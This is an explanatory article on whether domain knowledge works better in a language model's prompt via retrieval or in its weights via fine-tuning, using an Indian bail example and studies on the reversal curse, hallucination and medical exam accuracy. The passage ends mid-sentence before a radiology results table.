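# Domain knowledge in the prompt or in the weights: what experiments show about accuracy and explanations

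## What does it mean to put domain knowledge in the prompt or in the weights?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on very large amounts of general text and can answer questions on almost any subject. Specialised work often requires more specific knowledge. An insurance clerk has to follow one company's policy wording, and a doctor has to follow this year's guideline, which may contradict last year's. Someone who wants an existing model to work with such material can put it in the prompt, the text the model receives with each question, or train the model further on it, which changes the numbers inside the model, called its weights. Researchers have tried both in medicine, law, insurance, engineering and social science, and have compared how often the answers are right and how good the models' reasons are.

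### Language models, weights and prompts

In the technical sense, a language model is a system that predicts the next word of a text. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and the other candidates less. The program produces whole answers by repeatedly picking a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Strictly speaking, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

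The model calculates these probabilities from the input using fixed numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. They are set during pretraining, when the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in a text, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Any knowledge of medicine or law that the model retains from pretraining is stored in its weights.

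A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model when asking for an answer. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes the context and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes to predict the next token) but not the weights. Domain text in a prompt therefore doesn't affect the answer to the next user's question unless someone supplies it again.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model relying on its weights alone sometimes gives a wrong answer even when the weights hold the right fact. The weights also lack information about events after training and from private documents outside the training data.

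### A bail decision as an example

A small legal case can illustrate these ideas. A man in India is awaiting trial on a single charge, for an offence that carries at most three years in prison. He has no earlier conviction and has spent fourteen months in custody. Must the court release him?

The answer depends on section 479 of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, India's code of criminal procedure since 1 July 2024. Its general rule entitles a prisoner awaiting trial to release after half of the maximum sentence, here eighteen months. For a first-time offender the threshold is one third, here twelve months, so the man qualifies. In *Badshah Majid Malik versus Directorate of Enforcement & Ors* (2024), the Supreme Court of India released a prisoner in the same position, who faced a three-year maximum, had no past conviction and had served more than a third of that term. The court declined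 the prosecution's request to use an exception that allows longer detention.

The one-third threshold is new, and the Ministry of Home Affairs had to point it out to state governments and prison authorities in *Implementation of the provisions of Section 479* (2025). A model whose training text ends before the change is likely to apply the older half-way rule and answer that the man must wait four more months. It could support this answer with a fluent, well-argued reason that would have been correct until June 2024.

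### The prompt route

The simplest way to put domain knowledge in the prompt is to include a whole rulebook. The developer places the text of the code before the facts of the man's case and adds an instruction to decide under that code and give a reason. Current models accept inputs of tens or hundreds of thousands of words, so a statute or a clinical guideline often fits, but an archive of a hundred thousand judgments does not.

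For larger collections developers use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which searches the collection and inserts only what looks relevant. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, set out the usual procedure. Before any question arrives, the developer splits the documents into pieces, or chunks. An embedding model, which is a separate network, turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the embedding model turns that into a vector as well, and the program scores every chunk against it. A common score is the cosine similarity of the question vector q and the chunk vector d:

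cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program adds the k highest-scoring chunks to the question, and the language model answers the question using the combined text.

Retrieval settings differ a good deal between systems. *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a University of Toronto lecture (Shi, 2026), gives 200 to 300 tokens as the usual chunk size. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) used 512-token chunks with a 50-token overlap, cut from the explanations in a bank of medical exam questions. The program searched with the question and its four answer options together, dropped chunks beyond a set distance, and ranked the rest by a mix of vector similarity and shared words. It then inserted the top three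 into the prompt and told the model that they might be irrelevant.

That warning is reasonable, because the search can go wrong in several ways. If the splitter cuts section 479 just after the general rule, the search may return the half-way threshold without the exception for first-time offenders. The model then receives an accurate passage that leads to the wrong answer. Another sub-section withholds the benefit from people who face more than one charge, according to LiveLaw's commentary *When Exceptions Swallow The Rule*, so for a man with two charges the search would have to find that passage too.

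Specialist vocabulary also causes retrieval misses. *Golden-Retriever* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) deals with engineering documents at the storage company Western Digital. In a question about memory chips, standard RAG took "PUC" to mean "Process-Unit-Controller" instead of "Peripheral Under Cell". To prevent this, the paper's method looks up such terms in a company dictionary and adds the definitions to the question before the search.

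Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and called the searchable index of these passages non-parametric memory and the knowledge in a model's weights parametric memory. They showed that replacing the index updates the system's knowledge. They also trained the answering model and the question encoder. Later researchers found that a ready-made embedding model works without this extra training, and RAG now commonly means search without changing the weights.

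### The weight route

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new text. As in pretraining, a program compares the model's predictions with the text and adjusts the weights, but the developer chooses text from a narrower range.

In continued pretraining, that text consists of raw domain documents. On the Indian code, the program would go through section 479 token by token, and at the passage on first-time offenders it would adjust the weights to make "one-third" a more likely continuation. Formally, it increases the sum over all positions t of log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the token at position t. Ovadia and colleagues note that developers usually change the weights in much smaller steps than in the original pretraining, since large steps can erase earlier learning, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

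Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of an input x and a desired output y. Training raises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), so the model learns to produce y when given x. For example, x might be the facts of a past bail application and y the court's decision with its reasons. Developers also use SFT on general questions and commands to turn a raw next-word predictor into an assistant, which they call instruction tuning. According to Ovadia and colleagues, instruction tuning improves the quality of a model's responses but does not necessarily teach it new facts, and they chose continued pretraining for their own comparison.

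Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which later studies often use. A model consists largely of matrices, rectangular tables of weights. A matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns turns a list of k numbers into a list of d numbers. LoRA keeps W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

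W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. In the added branch, A maps the k input numbers to r numbers, and B maps those to the d outputs. B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model is unchanged when training begins. Training adjusts only A and B.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A together have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers to train, one for every 128 in the full matrix. At rank 8, the value used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), they have 65,536. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ and store the sum, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. A variant, QLoRA, reduces memory use further by storing the frozen weights at low precision.

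An update this small can be enough to teach a task. On GLUE, a set of sentence-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues got an average score of 89.0 from the model RoBERTa large by training 0.8 million parameters, compared with 88.9 from fine-tuning all 355 million. But GLUE tests skills such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a rulebook is mostly facts. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how many new facts a low-rank update can hold.

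### Knowledge and labelled cases

Section 479 is knowledge in the form of a statement or rule. A file of past bail applications, each with the court's decision, is a set of labelled cases and need not contain the rule. A model trained on the file can learn how often courts grant bail, which facts tend to go with refusal, and how orders are usually worded. Much of this helps predict the next decision, and none of it is in the statute.

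A developer can train a model on the statute or on solved cases, or paste either into the prompt. Textbooks call a few solved cases in a prompt "demonstrations". Jurafsky and Martin report that demonstrations with incorrect answers can still improve a system, apparently because they mainly help by showing the model the task and the output format. If that is right, part of the gain from solved cases does not come from domain knowledge.

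Many comparisons change both where the knowledge is put and what material the model gets. Researchers fine-tune one model on thousands of labelled cases, give an unmodified model only rules or passages, and attribute the difference in scores to whether the knowledge was in the prompt or the weights. For example, one pairing in *IBPS* (Srivastava, Raj and colleagues, 2025), a study of Indian bail decisions, compares models fine-tuned with 120,345 training cases to the original model with only statutes in its prompt. The study also includes other set-ups that help to separate the two effects.

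Ovadia and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles on each test subject and used the same collection for continued pretraining and for retrieval. Their tests were multiple-choice questions of fact, so the results are less directly relevant to tasks like the bail decision, where the model has to apply a rule to someone's circumstances.

### The two-by-two design

The two-by-two design covers every combination of weights (fine-tuned or not) and prompt (with or without domain knowledge). Comparing only a fine-tuned model with a prompted one leaves out half of these combinations.

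| | Question alone | Question plus domain text |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | A: the man's facts | B: the man's facts and section 479 |
| Fine-tuned weights | C: the man's facts | D: the man's facts and section 479 |

Everything else stays the same in the four cells. B − A is the effect of the domain text on the original model, and D − C is its effect on the fine-tuned model. C − A is the effect of fine-tuning without the text. The difference (D − C) − (B − A), called the interaction, shows whether the two routes reinforce or duplicate each other.

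Suppose the scores are 50 per cent in cell A, 60 in B, 65 in C and 67 in D. The text raises the original model's score by ten points and the fine-tuned model's by only two, so the interaction is minus eight points, which suggests that the two routes supply much the same thing. An experimenter who ran only B and C would find a five-point lead for fine-tuning, but could not tell how much either route had added to the original model or how much the two overlapped.

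Buskila ran an experiment of this form on two Google models with four billion parameters each, the general Gemma 3 and MedGemma, which Google adapted to medicine. Each model answered with and without retrieved passages, and the prompt template, retrieval procedure and degree of randomness in the output stayed the same. Buskila put 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to each of the four set-ups three times, making 15,276 calls in all. Because every set-up answered the same questions, Buskila could compare any two on only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong, and neither could benefit from having easier questions.

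This design is the fairest test of the two routes because it measures each from the same starting point and also combines them. However, the two routes may not receive the same material. Google adapted MedGemma on medical text and images, whereas Buskila's search drew on exam explanations, so a difference between the two effects could come from what each source contained. A stricter version would test all four combinations (neither route, each alone, and both) and use the same body of text for both routes, as Ovadia and colleagues did with three seven-billion-parameter models.

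In every cell, the model can give a reason with its answer, such as that the man should be released because he is a first-time offender and has served more than a third of the maximum sentence. Plausibility is how convincing and correct that reason seems to a reader, ideally a bail lawyer. Groundedness is whether the supplied text supports the reason, which here means that the passages in the prompt contain the one-third rule. Faithfulness is whether the rule determined the answer, rather than, for example, a general tendency to grant bail to people without a record. Because the prompts in cells A and C contain no statute, a reason there can be plausible, and even faithful, but can't be checked against supplied text.

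## How does using a fact from the prompt differ from using one learned in training?

A language model can often answer a question when the relevant sentence is in its prompt, yet fail the same question after training on that sentence. A model trained on a rulebook may therefore answer fewer questions about it correctly than a model given the rulebook in its prompt. Researchers have studied the difference mostly with invented facts, which can't have appeared in a model's pretraining data.

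### The reversal curse

The best-known example is *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned GPT-3 models on short statements about made-up celebrities, such as a film director called Daphne Barrington. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. Each statement appeared in 30 wordings.

When the question followed the training order, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time and the exact description for a name 50.0 per cent of the time. When the question reversed that order, it scored 0.0 per cent on names and 0.1 per cent on descriptions. It gave the right name no more probability than a random one, so it showed no sign of having learned the fact in that direction. But when the researchers put the statement in the prompt,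 every GPT-3 model reversed it at least 96 per cent of the time, including one with only 350 million parameters.

Larger models, different training settings and more data did not help. Neither did adding paraphrases of the facts or another group of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer "Who is B?" Training on "A is B" raises P(B | A is), the probability that B follows "A is". Answering the question depends on P(A | B is), which this training does not directly raise. A model with the sentence in its prompt doesn't need to have learned either probability. It predicts each token from all the tokens before it, which include both A and B, so it can copy A from the prompt.

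Berglund and colleagues also looked for the reversal curse in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. They treated this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. An and colleagues listed the reversal curse among their reasons for preferring retrieval to fine-tuning at Western Digital, though they did not test a fine-tuned model.

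### Later findings on reversal

Several groups have since weakened the reversal curse by changing how models are trained. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and got a one-billion-parameter model to reverse half of its facts, compared with almost none after training on forward statements alone.

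Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested what such remedies have in common. One method puts a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out before the full sentence, so the model sometimes has to predict A after seeing B. With this training, the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reversed 45.0 per cent of the held-out celebrity facts, compared with nearly zero after ordinary training. The score fell back to zero when the researchers never blanked out A, so the model had to practise predicting A from B.

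They also compared the model's activations for a fact and for its reverse, and found them about as far apart as those for unrelated facts. This suggests that the model stores "A is B" and "B is A" separately, although they looked only for simple linear links. If so, the remedies add a second fact to the weights without teaching the model that one follows from the other.

When a model fails on a fact it has met many times, the problem looks more like recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer direct and reverse questions about it in different wordings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent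 when they answered immediately. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, except when the models could choose from a list of answers.

Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model writes candidate answers into its context and can then check each one in the direction it learned the fact.

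### The same data in the prompt and in training

Reversal is only one kind of inference, and a fair comparison has to give both routes the same material. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt (in-context learning). For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated one another and longer contexts caused interference.

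They used four main datasets:

- The fictional celebrities of Berglund and colleagues.
- A hundred comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", with tests on the reversed statement.
- 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp.
- 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with real-world relations between them but nonsense words for every noun, verb and adjective.

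On the celebrities, the model was nearly perfect with the documents in its prompt and near zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always favoured names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. The prompt's advantage was smaller for the made-up comparisons. On syllogisms, the fine-tuned model did better than chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions also follow from word association, but the model did much better with the information in its prompt.

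The gap was smaller on the articles, though putting the facts in the prompt still worked moderately better overall. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, possibly because other statements in the articles supported them. For example, a statement that eagles have wings makes "eagles are birds" more likely. Neither method did well when the only fact in training about a category was its parent category and the test covered everything that followed from it.

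Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve the training data. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence and, with all the documents in its prompt, to list what followed from each one. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to the in-context score, and it beat in-context learning in many of the other tests. The inferences were already implicit in the original documents, and writing them out let the model learn them as ordinary sentences.

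These results come from one family of models that is now old, and from text full of nonsense words. The nonsense words may have lowered accuracy when the facts were in the prompt, since in-context accuracy fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrity names with nonsense. Model size also mattered, as a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on syllogisms when the facts were in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

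### New facts and invented answers

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to hallucinate, or invent answers.

The researchers first sorted questions about people, places and works by what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. They asked the model each question in ten prompts with different solved examples, and also randomly sampled its answers several times. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions that it had to answer using what it had learned in pretraining.

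The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When it reached its best score, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did no harm. As training continued and the model learned them, its answers to the other questions got worse. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear formula:

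accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

When a model already knows half the facts in its training set, learning the known half adds about 3.7 percentage points to test accuracy and learning the unknown half removes about 4.2. The formula behind these estimates accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in test accuracy. When the set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the original model had always got right fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data.

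Stopping early or removing unknown examples avoided most of the damage. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also worked. The model then declined to answer about two-fifths of the test questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8 per cent no matter how long training continued.

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main result by repeating the set-up with two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. As a model learned new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew well fell by about 15 points. That accuracy stayed level when the training set contained no new facts.

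A newer study by Kaplan and colleagues qualifies the common theory, favoured by Gekhman and colleagues, that a model trained to state things it does not know picks up a general habit of guessing. Kaplan's group tested this by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped 39 points with the realistic names and at most 4 with the codes, although a habit of guessing should have been equally strong in both cases.

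Their explanation is interference between similar entries. Suppose the model represents each subject as a vector. Learning a new fact about subject j then shifts the answer for an older subject h in proportion to the overlap between their vectors, k_j · k_h. For example, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, but a random code has too little in common with Milan to have this effect. However, Kaplan and colleagues tested relations that also appeared in training. Gekhman and colleagues found harm on relations that training had left out, so a guessing habit may still contribute.

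Self-distillation can reduce interference. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier frozen copy. This cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. With LoRA, the drop was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

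When a fine-tuned model gets a fact wrong, it may have learned the fact badly, or it may have learned it but fail to retrieve it for that form of question. Ordinary fine-tuning makes these causes hard to tell apart, because the model learns a fact and its wording together. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated them in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training in two stages on invented countries and capitals.

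In the first stage, one copy of a small model, Pythia-410M, was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy was trained on the same facts in five forms: statement, question, short dialogue, command and label ("Capital of A: B."). In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements, so any difference on the new facts had to come from the first stage. The scores below are the percentage of new capitals that each copy produced exactly.

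| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Both copies had learned the facts equally well, but the copy that had seen only statements failed when a prompt used a colon in place of "is". Its score on the list prompt, "- Capital of X:", stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the new facts. The five-form copy had in effect learned how to answer such prompts before it was trained on the facts, although it still did poorly on the two wordings least like anything it had seen.

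Jang and colleagues traced the difference to what they call the context state, the model's activations at the last token before the answer. When they took this state from a prompt that worked and inserted it into the statement-only copy as it processed the list prompt, accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 per cent. A state from a question about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1 per cent, and so did one from a question about currencies. The state therefore seems to carry a signal to retrieve the trained answer rather than the answer itself. Inserting the state from the list prompt into the statement prompt cut accuracy from 99.7 to 2.3 per cent.

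The context state also matters during training. In another test, the researchers left the training sentences unchanged but shifted the context state towards that of other question forms, then removed the shift for testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent after training without the shift and 10.0 per cent after training with a random one.

The paper lists three limits. Its facts were simple and artificial, and learning from natural text may work differently. The context state does not explain every failure of recall. The effect also depends on what the model already knows about a form of question, which may change with larger models and instruction tuning. The paper's data support this last point, since Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered 60.3 per cent of the list prompts after the same statement-only training. A current chatbot, which has had extensive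 training in answering questions, would probably show a smaller gap than Pythia-410M.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found something similar with a tiny model and artificial data. The model learned facts in pretraining that it could not produce in a new prompt format. Fine-tuning it in that format on half of the subjects let it produce facts about the other half.

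### Why paraphrases and questions help

These experiments show why developers are often advised to train on many versions of a text rather than on the text alone. Rewording a statement gives the model more ways to retrieve a fact, but the type of rewording matters. Jang and colleagues rewrote 5 per cent of the new facts as questions, labels and other request forms, and left the rest as plain statements. Accuracy on the list prompt for facts they had not rewritten rose from 0 to 38.1 per cent. When they used paraphrased statements instead, it reached 0.3 per cent. Questions help more because they train the model to produce the answer after the kind of text a user will later type.

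A model that learns to answer a form of question about some facts can answer it about others, but seeing some facts in both directions apparently does not teach it to reverse the rest. All the question forms that Jang and colleagues used name the country and ask for the capital. Berglund and colleagues included some facts in both orders, and the model still could not reverse the others. Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same with ordinary training, even though most of their training facts appeared in both directions. So a developer may need only a sample of facts in question form, but should include the reverse of every fact that users will ask about backwards. The augmentation by Lampinen and colleagues provides both, which probably accounts for much of its success.

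### Predictions for specialised tasks

Invented capitals are a long way from bail law, so what follows are predictions that domain experiments would have to test.

A model trained only on the raw text of section 479 should be able to continue the section's wording, but should often fail to apply it to a prisoner's circumstances. The statute goes from the section number to the rule, whereas an application starts with the facts of a case and asks for a decision. Training on questions and worked cases based on the statute should narrow the gap with a model that has the statute in its prompt. To test this, one could train separate copies of a model on the raw text, on paraphrases, and on questions with worked cases, then ask them all to apply the statute to the same cases. If the copy trained on raw text did as well as the others, the difficulty of retrieving facts learned in training would matter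 less for real documents than for invented facts.

Putting facts in the prompt should help most, compared with training them into the weights, when an answer combines several rules. For example, one man's case may depend on the general half-way threshold, the exception for first-time offenders and the exclusion of people with more than one charge. The syllogism results suggest this. The advantage should shrink with small models, with very long prompts, and when the model reasons at length before answering, since reasoning helps it recover stored facts.

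If interference is the main cause of lost knowledge, fine-tuning should do the most damage to facts closely related to the new material. A model that learns a new insurance policy should start to make mistakes about older policies with similar names and clauses, and one that learns a new drug should confuse it with drugs of the same family. A study would have to test related facts that the model knew before training, as well as the new material, to detect this.

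Fine-tuning on solved cases should help most in fields that pretraining already covered. Gekhman and colleagues found in experiments that the best training examples were facts the model got right only some of the time. Training on these improved its answers to other questions that it sometimes got right. General medicine probably contains many such facts. A company's private manual contains few, as do rules that changed after pretraining ended, so putting that information in the prompt should work better.

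## Which route answers knowledge questions more accurately?

Exam and trivia questions are the simplest test of the two routes, because each answer is a piece of knowledge that a program can mark right or wrong. Retrieval was mostly more accurate in comparisons from 2023 and 2024, but storing the knowledge in the weights was more accurate in a controlled medical test from April 2026. The studies asked different kinds of question and searched different collections, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

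### The early comparisons

Ovadia and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and Orca 2 on five subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test: anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory. Each model took each subject with and without five solved examples in the prompt. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, the original model with retrieved Wikipedia passages scored higher than the same model after continued pretraining on Wikipedia articles. On anatomy without solved examples, Mistral scored 55.6 per cent by itself, 57.0 after continued pretraining and 68.1 with retrieval.

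The retrieval scores are a little inflated because the researchers tried inserting one to five passages, and their main results give only the best score for each test. Mistral's anatomy score with retrieval ranged from 61.5 to 68.1 depending on the number of passages, and no single number worked best in every case.

The gap was much wider for new facts. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Retrieval searched the same passages. Mistral scored 48.1 per cent alone, 50.4 after fine-tuning and 87.5 with retrieval. Llama 2 scored 35.3 alone, 58.5 with retrieval and 21.9 after fine-tuning, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage raised Mistral to 58.8 and Llama 2 to 39.2, still below their scores with retrieval.

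In *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024) tested twelve models, with 80 million to 11.3 billion parameters, on questions about obscure subjects, such as "In what city was Lisa Miller born?" To put the knowledge in the weights, they trained the models on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the opening summary of each relevant Wikipedia page. To put it in the prompt, they first gave the models the summary of the right page every time, as an ideal search would.

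On PopQA, one of the three question sets, Llama 3 8B scored 32.5 per cent alone, 32.8 after fine-tuning and 81.3 with the ideal search. Some models gained more from fine-tuning (Mistral rose from 21.5 to 30.7), but none came close to its own score with retrieval. Real search engines put the right summary first for at most 59.4 per cent of the PopQA questions, and Llama 3 scored about 61.5 per cent with the best of them. About 20 points of the 49-point gain therefore depended on the search being ideal. The marking was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it.

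*Investigating the performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and fine-tuning* (Lakatos, Pollner and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using publications on maize growing, urban monitoring and COVID-19, and scored answers by their similarity to a reference answer. Retrieval led on three of four measures, most clearly on cosine similarity (0.54 against 0.36 for fine-tuning), while fine-tuning led on METEOR, a measure of word overlap (0.24 against 0.22). However, the fine-tuning scores are averages over four models, and the retrieval scores come from Llama 2 alone. Lakatos and colleagues also interpret the similarity scores as evidence that retrieval reduces hallucination, but an answer can closely resemble the reference and still get an important number wrong.

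Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) used similar measures in *Medical LLMs* to test five small models on health questions. Retrieval, with or without fine-tuning, mostly beat fine-tuning alone, but the same caution applies to this result.

The scores in these studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their models were small even at the time, and Ovadia and colleagues noted in 2023 that GPT-4 was already nearly perfect on some MMLU subjects, so neither route could improve those scores much. The result for unfamiliar facts is probably still relevant, because a model can copy an answer from a passage even if it never learned that answer in training.

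### Gemma and MedGemma on a medical licensing exam

Buskila's two-by-two test produced a different ranking. Its passages were exam explanations from MedMCQA, a bank of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Buskila left out the questions and answer options so that the search couldn't simply retrieve an answer. After the program dropped the most distant chunks, about 96 per cent of searches still returned at least one, and the average was 2.89 out of a possible three.

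Both models ran at 4-bit precision, a compressed format that suits ordinary computers. Buskila took the majority answer from three runs, which agreed at least 99 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of the 1,273 questions that each set-up answered correctly, with the number in brackets.

| | Question alone | Question plus passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 46.4% (591) | 47.3% (602) |
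| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 53.3% (678) | 51.4% (654) |

Medical training was worth 6.8 points. The passages added 0.9 points for the general model and took away 1.9 from the medical one.

To check whether such gaps could be due to chance, Buskila used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that separate two set-ups. Let b be the number of questions that only one set-up got right, and c the number that only the other got right. If the two were equally good, each of these b + c questions would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The statistic measures how far the split is from even:

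χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. When two set-ups are equally good, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time.

In the comparison of the two models without passages, only Gemma was right on 144 questions and only MedGemma on 231. The difference is 87 and the total is 375, so

χ² = (87 − 1)² / 375 = 7,396 / 375 = 19.72

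An even split would be 187.5 each. The standard deviation for 375 coin tosses is √375 / 2, or about 9.7, so 231 is about four and a half standard deviations above an even split. Chance would produce a split this lopsided less than once in ten thousand tries. MedGemma is better at this exam, but this calculation doesn't show why.

For Gemma with and without passages, the counts are 156 questions that it got right only with them and 145 that it got right only without them:

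χ² = (11 − 1)² / 301 = 100 / 301 = 0.33

The passages changed the outcome on 301 questions, nearly a quarter of the exam, but did about as much harm as good. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time (p = 0.56). The same counts give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain of roughly −1.8 to +3.5 percentage points, so Buskila could have missed a gain of two or three points but not one of ten.

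For MedGemma the corresponding counts are 124 and 148, which give a test statistic of 1.94, also below the 3.84 threshold. With the passages, Gemma answered 11 more questions correctly and MedGemma 24 fewer, so the interaction is minus 35 questions, or just under three percentage points. Chance could easily explain a difference of this size, because its standard error is about √(301 + 272), or 24 questions, if the two changes are independent. A negative interaction is also what one would expect if MedGemma already knew much of what the passages contained.

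### Does knowledge in the weights dominate?

Buskila concluded that, for small models run locally, knowledge in the weights appears to matter more than knowledge in the prompt. The data support the narrower claim that MedGemma beat Gemma and that the passages tested helped neither model.

The passages are the most obvious weakness. They are explanations written for another country's exam, nobody selected them to answer these questions, and Buskila describes them as broad but not authoritative. A curated guideline or textbook might have done better. The weight route used far richer material, which a hospital or small company could not easily reproduce. A version of Gemma fine-tuned only on the explanations that the search used would probably gain less than 6.8 points, because models learn poorly from raw text.

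Compression to 4 bits may also have affected the two models differently. Both models' training data may have included some of the questions, since the exam set is public. Buskila saw no reason to think this favoured either model, although the training data of a model adapted on medical text seems more likely to have included a medical benchmark.

Other recent studies vary what Buskila held fixed. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, used the same 1,273 questions but searched medical textbooks. They split the books at chapter and section boundaries, because splitting at a fixed length had given results no better than no retrieval. In their best set-up, a language model also rewrote each question as a short search query, and a second model re-ranked the results. The accuracy of Med42, an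 eight-billion-parameter medical model, rose from 55.5 to 60.5 per cent (p = 0.00027). That of a Gemma 3 model rose from 55.9 to 58.8 per cent at best. These are the best of 40 configurations, all scored on the exam itself, so the real gains are probably somewhat smaller. Still, they suggest that Buskila's choice of passages mattered. Med42 and Gemma are from different model families, so the study can't show how much medical training helped.

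Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, tested Gemma 3 and MedGemma at two sizes on 104 radiology questions. They compared a single search of Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed reference site, with a multi-step procedure that searched the same site for each answer option separately, refined its queries and compiled a report of the evidence for and against each one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

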